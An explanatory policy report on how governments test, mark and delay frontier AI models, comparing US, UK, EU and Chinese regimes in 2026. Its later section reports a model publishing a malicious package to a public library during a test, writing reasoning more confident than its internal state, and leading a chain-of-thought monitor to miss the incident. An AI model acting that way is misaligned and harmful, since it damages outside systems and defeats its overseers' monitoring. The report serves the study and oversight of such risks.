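# Government levers over frontier generative AI: testing before release, marked outputs and compelled delay

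## Frontier models, the three levers and the systems they are meant to protect

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the current limit of capability. Generative models produce text, computer code, images, audio or video on request. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build the leading American models, and Chinese firms such as Moonshot AI and DeepSeek compete with them.

Governments have three main levers over a frontier model around the time of its release. They can test it before public release. They can require its outputs to carry a mark, meaning any machine-readable sign that AI made or altered the content. They can also compel delay, which covers postponing, restricting or withdrawing the model, by formal order or by pressure backed by a legal power. The levers matter most for downstream systems, which are the products, software, channels, checks and later models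 that a frontier model affects but its developer does not run.

### How a model reaches the public

A model is a very large set of numbers called weights. In training, an algorithm adjusts billions or trillions of these weights until the system can predict, and eventually generate, humanlike content, as Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains. Developers then do a further round of training, called post-training, to shape how the model behaves and reasons. The total arithmetic required is the model's training compute, which laws count in single operations (FLOP). Third Way, a US think tank, compares compute to the number of times the beads move on an abacus.

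A developer's own staff can use a finished model before anyone outside does, and California law already covers this stage. SB 53, the state's statute on frontier models (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025), requires large developers to send the state's emergency office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months.

Selected outside organisations often get a limited preview next. OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on June 26, 2026, and by July 8 the US government had cleared a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. After general release, people use the model through an app, and other companies' software connects to it through a programming interface (API). Cloud companies and marketplaces resell that access. One marketplace,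 OpenRouter, offers developers hundreds of competing systems, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Businesses then build products on the model. There can be several contracts between the provider, the company that develops a model or system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, the company that uses it in its own work or service.

An open-weight release shortens this path because the developer publishes the weights, and anyone with enough hardware can run the model privately or change it. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters (weights), is among the largest open-weight models so far.

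When a model counts as "released" is partly a legal question. Under SB 53, which uses the word "deploy", a developer deploys a model when it lets an outside party use, change or copy the model, or build it into other software. The definition excludes access given mainly so that others can develop or evaluate the model. Giving a model to an outside tester therefore does not trigger the duties that come with deployment, but on a plain reading, a preview for paying customers does.

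### Where each lever acts along that path

Test access is permission for a government body or outside evaluator to examine a model. It fits naturally between the end of training and general release, because evaluators generally cannot measure a model's capabilities until it has been trained. Under the June 2026 US executive order, for instance, access would last up to 30 days before a developer gives the model to other trusted partners.

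Marking happens after testing, each time the model generates something. The two main kinds of mark are watermarks, which are patterns in the content itself, and signed metadata, which is a cryptographic record attached to the file. According to the European Commission, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to make outputs detectable as AI-generated and deployers to disclose deepfakes, meaning images, audio or video that resemble real people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. Marks are useful to the person or program that receives the output, but they do not limit what the model can do.

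A government could compel delay by halting a training run, holding back a release, or cutting off access to a model already in use. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to cut off access to two Anthropic models.

All three levers are much less effective on models with open weights. According to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), US regulators cannot directly control a Chinese lab's release. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated twenty ways of governing models while they run and found that fine-tuning (cheap further training by someone other than the developer) removes the enforcement measures built into the model. Controls on an outside platform can survive, but a person running the weights on private hardware does not need to use any platform.

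### Four kinds of downstream system

Products built on the model are the most familiar kind. Fortune (2026) reported that Cursor, which makes AI tools for programmers, used a Kimi model to help build its coding agent, Composer 2. A product like this depends on the model continuing to work and staying accessible.

Another kind is software and infrastructure that someone could use the model to attack. The operator of such a system, such as a rural hospital running old software, may never have bought or used any AI. Anthropic previewed its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026, and by June it had found thousands of software vulnerabilities by Anthropic's count, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The hospital needs time to repair its systems before the same ability is widely available.

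Other systems rely on telling real content from generated content. They include social platforms, courts, schools, and banks that open accounts remotely by comparing a customer's selfie video with a passport photograph. If a model can generate a convincing video of the passport's owner, the comparison proves little, and the bank needs some other sign of where the video came from.

Earlier models also affect later ones, because developers train on text and images that the earlier models produced. Some do this deliberately. Fortune reported that Thinking Machines, an American AI company, used Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its model Inkling. Developers can also do it by accident when they collect web pages without knowing which ones a model wrote.

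The needs of these systems can conflict. Withdrawing a model may give the hospital a few more weeks but immediately break a product that customers depend on. A mark that helps the bank doesn't help the hospital, because an attacker who uses a model to find a flaw has no reason to pass on the output with its mark intact.

### The legal forms a lever can take

A statute is the firmest form. It binds the companies it covers until a legislature changes it or a court strikes it down, and it usually carries penalties. SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation, while New York's RAISE Act allows $3 million for repeat violations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). The New York law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both laws impose duties only on model developers, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, so a company that only resells a model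 or builds on it has no duties under either.

A code of practice adds detail to a statute's general requirements. Providers and deployers can choose to use the EU's code on marking, which independent experts drafted, to show that they meet their Article 50 duties. A voluntary agreement, such as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that companies signed at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, is not based on a statute.

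An executive order is an instruction from the US president to federal agencies, and it can reach companies only through powers that Congress has already granted. Presidents can issue and revoke these orders quickly. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers to report on their largest models, but the next administration revoked it. Export controls come from older laws on sending sensitive technology abroad, so an agency can apply them to a particular company's product without a new AI statute.

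Measures described as "voluntary" in this field can still involve legal obligations. The EU code is an optional way to show compliance with mandatory duties, and a company that stays out of it must prove compliance some other way. In California, SB 53 gives legal force to companies' own promises by requiring large developers to publish and comply with the frameworks they write for managing catastrophic risk. The statute also forbids materially false statements about that compliance.

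In Washington, the pressure on developers comes from a separate legal power, export controls, which the government holds in reserve. The June 2026 order offers developers a voluntary framework and expressly disclaims any licensing requirement. Ten days later, the government imposed export controls on Anthropic, and two weeks after that OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 launch at the government's request. The Center for American Progress, a think tank sharply critical of the administration, concludes that the framework is voluntary "in name only". OpenAI's announcement confirms the request but does not say the company agreed out of fear of export controls, so the evidence for that motive is the timing. Still, a company deciding whether to refuse a request will naturally consider what the government could do next. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* notes that government purchasing adds another incentive,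 because firms that want federal contracts must meet the conditions attached to them.

### Drawing the line around "frontier"

Any rule for frontier models has to define which models it covers. The Seoul commitments define a frontier model as a highly capable general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most advanced ones, a relative test that *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) presents alongside other definitions. This test does not go out of date, but a developer cannot easily tell in advance whether its next model will qualify, and a regulator has no fixed quantity to check. Lawmakers have mostly preferred measurable criteria.

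| Rule | Where the line falls | How it can move |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 training operations creates a presumption of systemic risk, which the developer can rebut | The Commission can amend the threshold |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 training operations; heavier duties for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | The legislature can act on yearly recommendations |
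| New York RAISE Act | California's definitions, since amendments in March 2026 | The legislature can amend it; a state office can make rules on implementation |
| US executive order, June 2026 | A score on a classified test of cyber capabilities | The government sets the threshold; the director of the National Security Agency designates models |

**Compute.** *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that when the 2023 Biden order introduced the 10^26 threshold into US policy, the most capable models had used at most half that amount of compute, so only future models would exceed it. The main argument for using compute as the measure, according to the same paper, is that a developer can estimate it before training starts and others can verify it more readily than a capability.

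Compute thresholds use compute as a proxy for capability and capability as a proxy for risk, and both proxies are becoming less reliable. In September 2024, the month California's governor vetoed an earlier compute-based bill, OpenAI released a first version of o1, which reasons at length before it answers, and the much smaller o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, observe that o1-mini could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Such models become more capable by computing more while they answer, and training thresholds don't count that computation. Ansari suggests that a capability needing 10^26 training operations in a conventional design might need only 10^24 in one that does more computation at the time of use, though these figures are illustrative. Developers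 can also distil a large model, training a smaller one on its outputs, and get much of the ability for a fraction of the compute. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

A fixed compute threshold also covers more models every year. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identified xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model over 10^26 FLOP. It projected about 30 notable models above that threshold by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, argues from these projections that a rule meant for a handful of systems will burden developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk.

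Training compute is also hard to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include compute spent on generating synthetic training data, or on runs that failed and had to restart. Outsiders often have to guess. When a developer publishes too little, Epoch AI infers training compute from benchmark scores, and its own checks found these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 took between 5×10^25 and 2×10^26 operations to train, a range that includes the legal threshold.

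**Revenue and spending.** A threshold based on the company avoids most of these problems. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose covering any developer that spends more than, for example, $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Frontier companies change more slowly than models do, and a rule aimed at the company can cover risks that aren't tied to a single model, such as the theft of a secret training method. A company's research spending is also quite different from the compute used to train one model. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* found that final training runs account for only a minority of what developers spend on research compute.

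A company-based threshold misses small firms with very capable models, and building such a model does not always take the biggest budget. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said in 2026 that the company could not afford just to add more compute and had to concentrate on research and efficiency, Fortune reported. Yet its Kimi K3 model tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a broad text ranking by the evaluator Arena, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Under SB 53, a developer below the $500 million revenue threshold would still owe a basic transparency report and incident reports if its model passed 10^26 operations, but it would not have to publish a risk framework. In the statute's findings, California's legislators acknowledged that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and called for further legislation.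 Brookings reports a related worry that firms will structure themselves to stay just below a threshold.

**Tested capability.** Testing for the dangerous ability itself removes the need for proxies, and of the three approaches it comes closest to what governments worry about. But the result arrives only after training, too late to govern the training run. The threshold in the June order covers only cyber capabilities, so it would miss a model that was unremarkable at hacking but gave real help with biological weapons. Because the benchmark is classified, developers have to ask the government whether their models meet the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan also object that if finding a dangerous capability brings a company under regulation, the company has a reason not to look for one.

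Whichever measure a law uses, someone has to keep it current, and the record of doing so is poor. In the 1990s the United States defined supercomputers for export control by their theoretical operations per second. Ordinary commercial machines soon passed the limit, and officials raised it repeatedly, but the measure itself eventually became obsolete, which left the controls ineffective for several years. California requires its Department of Technology to recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the state's definitions, though only the legislature can change them.

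## How governments obtain access to a model before release

Before release, a frontier model exists only on computers that its developer owns or rents, so a government that wants to test it needs either the developer's cooperation or a law that compels access. The United States and the United Kingdom rely on cooperation. The European Union and China have legal powers, but only China requires a government check before a public launch, and that check mostly concerns the content of a model's answers.

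### The June 2026 executive order

The main American instrument is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* traces it to Anthropic's Mythos, which the company said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. A leaked draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model. PBS's *Trump signs executive order* reported that on May 21 Trump called off a signing event because he disliked the text, and that he said he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China. The signed version allows 30 days. CSIS thinks the cut was probably a compromise between officials worried about cyber risk and others who shared the industry's fear of regulation. A shorter period was also more practical, because 90 days is longer than a whole product cycle, according to the commentary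 *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing*.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in full in the Federal Register, lets a developer start the process by asking the government whether a model still under development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, applies the classified cyber benchmark and decides after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. If the model qualifies, the period of government access can begin, and the developer and the government together choose the "trusted partners" who get the model next.

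The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could offer a week and still be within the framework. Under the order's text, the period ends when the first outside partners get the model, which may be weeks before the public does. Many accounts suggest a later end, including Forlini (2026), *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, which describes the 30 days as days before public release. Someone has to run the model to get a benchmark score, so the government presumably needs some access before the 30 days begin. The order has no rule for that earlier stage, and it doesn't specify whether evaluators get the weights, an API or a version without safeguards.

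Under the order, officials are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but they have no duty to tell the public or Congress. The order sets no consequence for a bad result. The clause that disclaims licensing also disclaims preclearance and permits. Another clause, standard in executive orders, prevents anyone from using the order to sue the government, so a developer that disputed its designation would have to base its challenge on some other law.

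A bad test result could still help people outside the company. The order directs CISA to make it easier for operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. It also sets up a clearinghouse under the Treasury to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. A hospital has no right to see the government's test, so it would benefit mainly through these channels.

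### Access by agreement: CAISI and the British institute

American officials were testing unreleased models well before the order. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the AI testing centre at NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Its evaluators test whether models can help with cyberattacks and with biological and chemical weapons, a wider range of risks than the order's cyber benchmark covers.

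Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first testing agreements in August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the new administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined on May 5, 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

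According to the NIST announcement, which gives the clearest public account of what developers hand over, they frequently supply models with safeguards reduced or removed. Otherwise, testers would struggle to tell whether a model that refuses to write an exploit is unable to write one or merely trained to decline. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings and assessments after release. Specialists from other agencies can take part and send feedback through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce, so officials outside the Commerce Department may also see the results.

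The administration decides whether anyone else sees CAISI's findings. On June 26, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to two White House officials about reports that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing them. Budd (2026) asked the officials to allow as much publication as possible. He pointed out that CAISI's published work on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. Publication directly benefits downstream companies because they can read an evaluation before they build on a model.

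CAISI's position in the government is also uncertain. The order puts the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge of the benchmark and the framework, gives NIST's director a consulting role, and doesn't mention CAISI. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's analysis, stresses that an intelligence agency, not a civilian body like NIST, makes the final decision on which models are covered. The centre had also just changed leaders. Tom's Hardware reported that Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, was forced out as director after four days.

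The UK also obtains access by agreement with companies. Its AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and was renamed in February 2025. It has no statutory power to demand a model, so it must negotiate both access and the scope of each test. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release, then published reports on both.

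When a test under these agreements produces a bad result, the evaluators discuss it with the developer. NIST (2025) reported that CAISI and the British institute found security problems in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, and that both companies made improvements and wrote about them publicly. This supports voluntary testing, but the companies had strong commercial reasons to fix these flaws. It is weaker evidence of what a company would do if evaluators advised it to hold back a profitable model.

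Two governments testing the same model also have to settle who goes first. Under Executive Order 14409, the US government gets its preview before any other trusted partner. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, treats this exclusive preview as part of a wider shift towards handling frontier AI as a security matter. In September 2026, Washington reportedly asked to test models first. The order matters because release dates are often fixed in advance, so an institute that receives a model late has less time to find a problem and the developer has less time to fix it.

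### The framework that nobody outside can read

The June order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework. On August 3 a White House official confirmed that it was complete but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Officials briefed companies the next day. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before that meeting, and that the framework would probably mirror evaluations already under way. Forlini reported that attendees included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms, and that the White House had no plans to publish the framework.

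Some details of the US testing process are known. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the tests measure whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, and that companies can decline to take part. The process applies to certain models whose code is not released to the public, according to Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). If so, an open-weight model might never be tested under it, even though its developer cannot recall it after release. Companies were already cooperating. Google, for instance, had provided its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, Forlini noted.

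Protect Democracy, a US non-profit, sued four agencies and White House offices under the Freedom of Information Act on September 1. It wanted the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis for the process. On September 9, a coalition urged Trump to release the framework and develop it in the open, in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The government reached an agreement with Protect Democracy that month. But in November the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

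### The White House accord

On September 29 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now owns xAI) signed a voluntary accord that relies on the companies' own checks. Its published terms give the government no right to examine a model. Each company is to run internal controls and have an independent external auditor assess whether they work. A committee of the company's board then reviews the reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The controls should monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (how far its behaviour matches what its developers intend) and stop it from breaking into computer systems.

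Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities "morally binding" and that the White House announced no way of enforcing it. The commitment's text leaves room for later laws and regulations on the same steps. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, is not among the six signatories.

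The commitments had no dates for two months, until the White House published a timetable on December 3 after a meeting with the administration's AI task force (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies also aim to have held a board committee meeting on compliance by then.

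The auditors therefore start work a month before the standards they will presumably audit against are due, and they have no deadline for finishing. It will be easy to see whether the companies have hired auditors by the December deadline, but that will not show whether their controls work. How much anyone learns about the controls from the audits will depend on what the auditors may inspect and whether anyone beyond the board reads their conclusions.

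### Europe's powers to demand and evaluate

In the EU, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models with fines. Under Article 91, it can demand the documentation that a provider must keep and any further information it needs to assess compliance. The AI Office may first open a "structured dialogue" with the provider.

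Article 92 also allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself, either because the provider's documents were not enough to judge compliance or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a formal alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The office can bring in outside experts and request access through an API or by "further appropriate technical means", including source code. A provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If an evaluation raises serious concern, the Commission can require the provider to reduce the risk, and Article 93 also allows it to have the model restricted or recalled.

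These powers are strong, but they do not establish a routine pre-release test. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the compute threshold, or of learning that it will meet it. Officials therefore often know that a large model is coming, but the provider can release it without waiting for an evaluation or approval. Providers are responsible for most of the testing, since Article 55 requires them to evaluate their models with systemic risk, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour.

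The Safety and Security chapter of the general-purpose AI code of practice, published in July 2025, adds a timetable. This code is separate from the marking code, but both are optional ways to show compliance. A company that signs the chapter writes a framework for managing four main risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each new model, it also writes a report that explains its tests and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The company should send the AI Office this report by the time the model goes on the market, but a company acting in good faith can send an interim version then and the full report up to 15 business days later.

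The chapter also calls for independent outside evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or the company searched early and found nobody qualified. The company publishes summaries only where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, and xAI signed only this chapter. Meta refused to sign, so the AI Office may ask it for more information.

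European officials therefore learn a good deal about a model around its release, but from the company's own account. CAISI's evaluators may have weeks with a version that has no safeguards, but they can't require the company to provide it. The AI Office can require access, but normally only after reading documents and finding a reason to do so.

### China's check before public launch

China's interim measures on generative AI services, in force since August 15, 2023, require a security assessment and a filing before a service opens to the public if it can influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers most public chatbots. The company first tests its own service and submits the results to the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. Officials then question the model themselves, and the file goes to the national regulator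 for a decision. The process can take months.

A technical standard from February 2024 sets the pass marks. The company must prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, including political content, discrimination and privacy violations. Staff draw 1,000 of these at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample from a separate set of questions it should not answer. The standard caps refusals at 5% on questions the model ought to answer, to discourage companies from passing by making it refuse everything. Companies must also check samples of their training data.

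A service that fails the test cannot lawfully open to the public, so this is the only one of these regimes in which a routine test decides whether a launch goes ahead. The regulator publishes lists of the services that have passed, but not their test results. A company that builds on a registered model goes through a lighter local registration, so many downstream products rely on the first assessment.

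The check is a poor test for the dangers that concern CAISI, because a model can pass every question about politics and privacy and still be very good at finding software flaws. The check applies to services offered to the public in mainland China, and on a plain reading, a developer that only publishes weights for people elsewhere to download is not offering such a service. China's strict launch rule therefore does little to protect a hospital in another country from an attack that uses a Chinese open-weight model.

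### Bills that would make testing a duty

Several proposals in the US Congress would replace agreements with legal obligations. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, goes furthest on testing. It would set up an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy, which runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part and, on request, hand over material that could include code, training data and model weights. Developers that deployed a model without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day.

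The bill requires developers to participate in testing before release, but it does not set a score that a model must reach. Its main prohibition would not stop a developer that cooperated fully from deploying a model with terrible results, though another law might. Handing over weights also increases the risk of theft, because each additional copy is another target. This problem rarely comes up in public with CAISI's voluntary agreements, since the parties can settle the form of access case by case.

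The FRONTIER Act would divide its requirements into tiers and have licensed, independent verifiers check compliance. Under the White House accord, by contrast, each company hires its own auditor. An auditor that depends on a company for repeat business has some reason to be lenient, but if it needed a licence, losing that would hurt it more than losing the company's business. However, few organisations can test a frontier model well, and many of the people who can have worked for the companies they would examine.

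Another bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, combines transparency duties, independent audits and security testing, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. The same article describes a proposal to require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders after it receives a report of a serious AI incident. Congress has no right to that information under the August framework.

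### How the regimes compare

| Regime | Legal force | Timing | Depth of access | Publication | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order and August framework | Voluntary | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model | Not specified in the order | Framework secret; benchmark classified | No consequence in the order |
| CAISI agreements | Voluntary | Before and after release | Often a model with safeguards reduced or removed | At the administration's discretion | Feedback to the developer |
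| White House accord | Voluntary, "morally binding" | Auditors hired by December 31, 2026; minimum controls by January 31, 2027 | Auditor assesses the company's controls | Reports go to a board committee | No enforcement mechanism |
| UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary | Often before release | Varies by agreement | Selected reports | Feedback to the developer |
| EU AI Act | Statute with fines | When the AI Office has legal grounds; release does not wait | Documents, API, source code | Mostly confidential | Required mitigation, restriction or recall |
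| EU code, Safety and Security chapter | Optional way to comply with the Act | Report due by release, with limited extensions | Company's account of its tests; outside evaluators with exceptions | Summaries where needed | AI Office can use its powers under the Act |
| China's launch assessment | Binding regulation | Before public launch | Questions to the model; checks on training data | List of services that passed | No lawful public launch |

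### The argument over voluntary access

Supporters of voluntary testing point out that the president has no evident authority to make companies submit their models, as Ball and Frazier (2026) argued in *Kicking the Tires* a month before the order. CAISI and CISA, however, already had the tools for a voluntary system. Congress could supply the authority but has not agreed on a law. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters in September that technological change had made the proposals in an earlier House task force report obsolete, according to Duball. By contrast, officials had the voluntary framework ready in 60 days. But a statute need not fix every technical detail. The EU put the legal duties in the Act and the testing practice in a code that experts can revise.

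Trust is harder to measure. A developer that expects a cooperative partner may provide a model without safeguards, explain the model's weaknesses and let its engineers talk to the evaluators. If it is compelled to give access, it has more reason to provide only what its lawyers say the law requires. CAISI's 40 evaluations support the claim about cooperation, but there is little evidence to test the claim about compulsion because the AI Office has had its enforcement powers for only a few months.

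The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, also argues that a government that can withhold approval might start by asking for guardrails against cyberweapons and later ask why a model disagrees with federal policy. This is a serious objection to licensing, and China's test of political content shows how such a system can work. It is less persuasive as a defence of the current American framework, because an administration can change unpublished criteria without anyone outside noticing. A statute would at least put the permitted grounds in writing.

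Secrecy is useful in cyber testing because if benchmark questions became public, developers could train on them and the scores would lose their meaning. Detailed results might also tell attackers which model to use. Tech Policy Press accepts that some technical detail should stay classified, but argues that officials could still publish the kinds of capability that trigger designation, the standard of evidence and the NSA director's decision process. Publishing these would not reveal any test questions. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision to keep the whole framework secret "baffling", Forlini reported.

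The companies themselves suffer from a lack of predictability. A developer planning a launch needs to know whether its model will be covered and how long a review might take. So do customers that have promised products that depend on the model by a certain date. A signatory to the EU code can read in advance what its report must contain, but Semafor pointed out that under the American framework, a smaller company that missed the August briefing would have to decide whether to opt in without knowing what it was opting into.

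Negotiating separately with each company also risks unequal treatment. Officials can offer one company a quick review and another a slow one, and outsiders have no common rule by which to judge the difference. Protect Democracy accuses the administration of playing companies off against one another and of retaliating against AI firms that set limits on the use of their technology. The group is a critic of the government and a party to litigation, so its account is partisan, but the risk does not depend on this administration's motives.

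The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director has authority over both the standard and whether a model meets it, so no qualified outsider can catch an error. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, act as third-party assessors, with the final decision left to cleared officials. These centres already have secure facilities and take no money from the developers they would assess. The paper also recommends that NIST publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner, which nobody outside government can currently check. Third-party assessment would take extra time, which would be hard to fit into a 30-day period.

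Most of these complaints concern secrecy more than voluntariness, and the White House could address many of them immediately by publishing the framework. Statutory access would not guarantee openness either, since much of the EU process is confidential. Publishing the framework would not, however, settle what happens when a developer refuses an evaluation. The EU has a published penalty for refusal, while the American framework has no stated penalty, though the government could resort to export controls.

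## What a pre-release test can establish

A developer that agrees to a government test still has to decide how much access to give the evaluators. They may only be able to send the model questions, or they may get a version without safeguards, the model's internal reasoning, or even its weights and training records. What they can learn depends on this access and on whether they are measuring the model's abilities, its own conduct or the strength of its safeguards.

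### What each level of access can show

Evaluators with query access send the model requests and read its answers, as a customer would. Chinese officials question chatbots in much this way before launch. This is a reasonable check on how the finished product treats ordinary requests, but a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done what was asked.

Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests and also run classifiers, separate programs that detect and block misuse. If evaluators test a version without these safeguards, they can ask for an attack directly and see whether the model can carry it out. The result describes the model's underlying ability, which matters if someone steals the weights or gets past the safeguards, but not the product that customers will use.

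Deeper access helps evaluators work out why a model did something. They can read its chain of thought, the working that frontier models write out before they act. They can also examine its activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it runs, for signs of what the model is representing at a given moment.

During a cyber test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software, and 15 systems installed it. In its first report, on July 30, 2026, Anthropic accepted that the model had mistaken the internet for a simulation, because the model had repeatedly written in its chain of thought that the internet was simulated.

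Anthropic revised that view in September. Its researchers had rerun the model from points in the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, and its behaviour barely changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies that saw the same outputs without the preceding context were much more likely to judge the system real. The activations were weak evidence that some of the model's statements were more confident than its internal state. An evaluator who had read only the chain of thought would probably have accepted the first explanation, as Anthropic initially did.

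Evaluators who have the weights can retrain the model and test how easily its safeguards can be removed. This is most useful before an open-weight release, because anyone can do the same afterwards. Training records can show where a habit came from, or at least rule out some explanations. To find the source of Mythos 5's slanted reading of evidence, Anthropic searched records going back to its Claude 4 models. It found instances of the habit during training, but no increase as training went on and no single cause. More training on aligned behaviour reduced the habit. For an outside check, Anthropic gave METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, wide access to transcripts and let its employees share confidential information. That agreement runs for eight weeks at first, longer than the whole period of government access under the June order.

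### Capability, safeguards and conduct

A capability test measures what a model can do when someone tells it to attack a target. In a safeguard test, skilled people get the full product, and evaluators measure how hard they have to work to misuse it. In a conduct test, the model gets a legitimate task and some opportunity to overstep, and evaluators count how often it does. In its plans for its Astra models, OpenAI treats misuse by malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself as separate dangers, and its safeguards have to stop both.

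A good result in one kind of test is weak evidence about the others. A capable model may be safe to offer if its safeguards hold, while a less capable one can do damage if it acts outside the limits of its task. The software around the model also makes a large difference. In one set of hacking tests, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could drop more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and supporting software.

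Safeguards have their own weaknesses, as CAISI and the British institute found in 2025. After its 2026 incidents, Anthropic found that the classifiers on its Claude Fable 5 model would have blocked the three main ones. But new monitors that review the chain of thought after a run would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

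### What government evaluators have measured

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published the most detailed government results on cyber ability. It tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview before deployment with two kinds of exercise. One was capture-the-flag, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve hidden data. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

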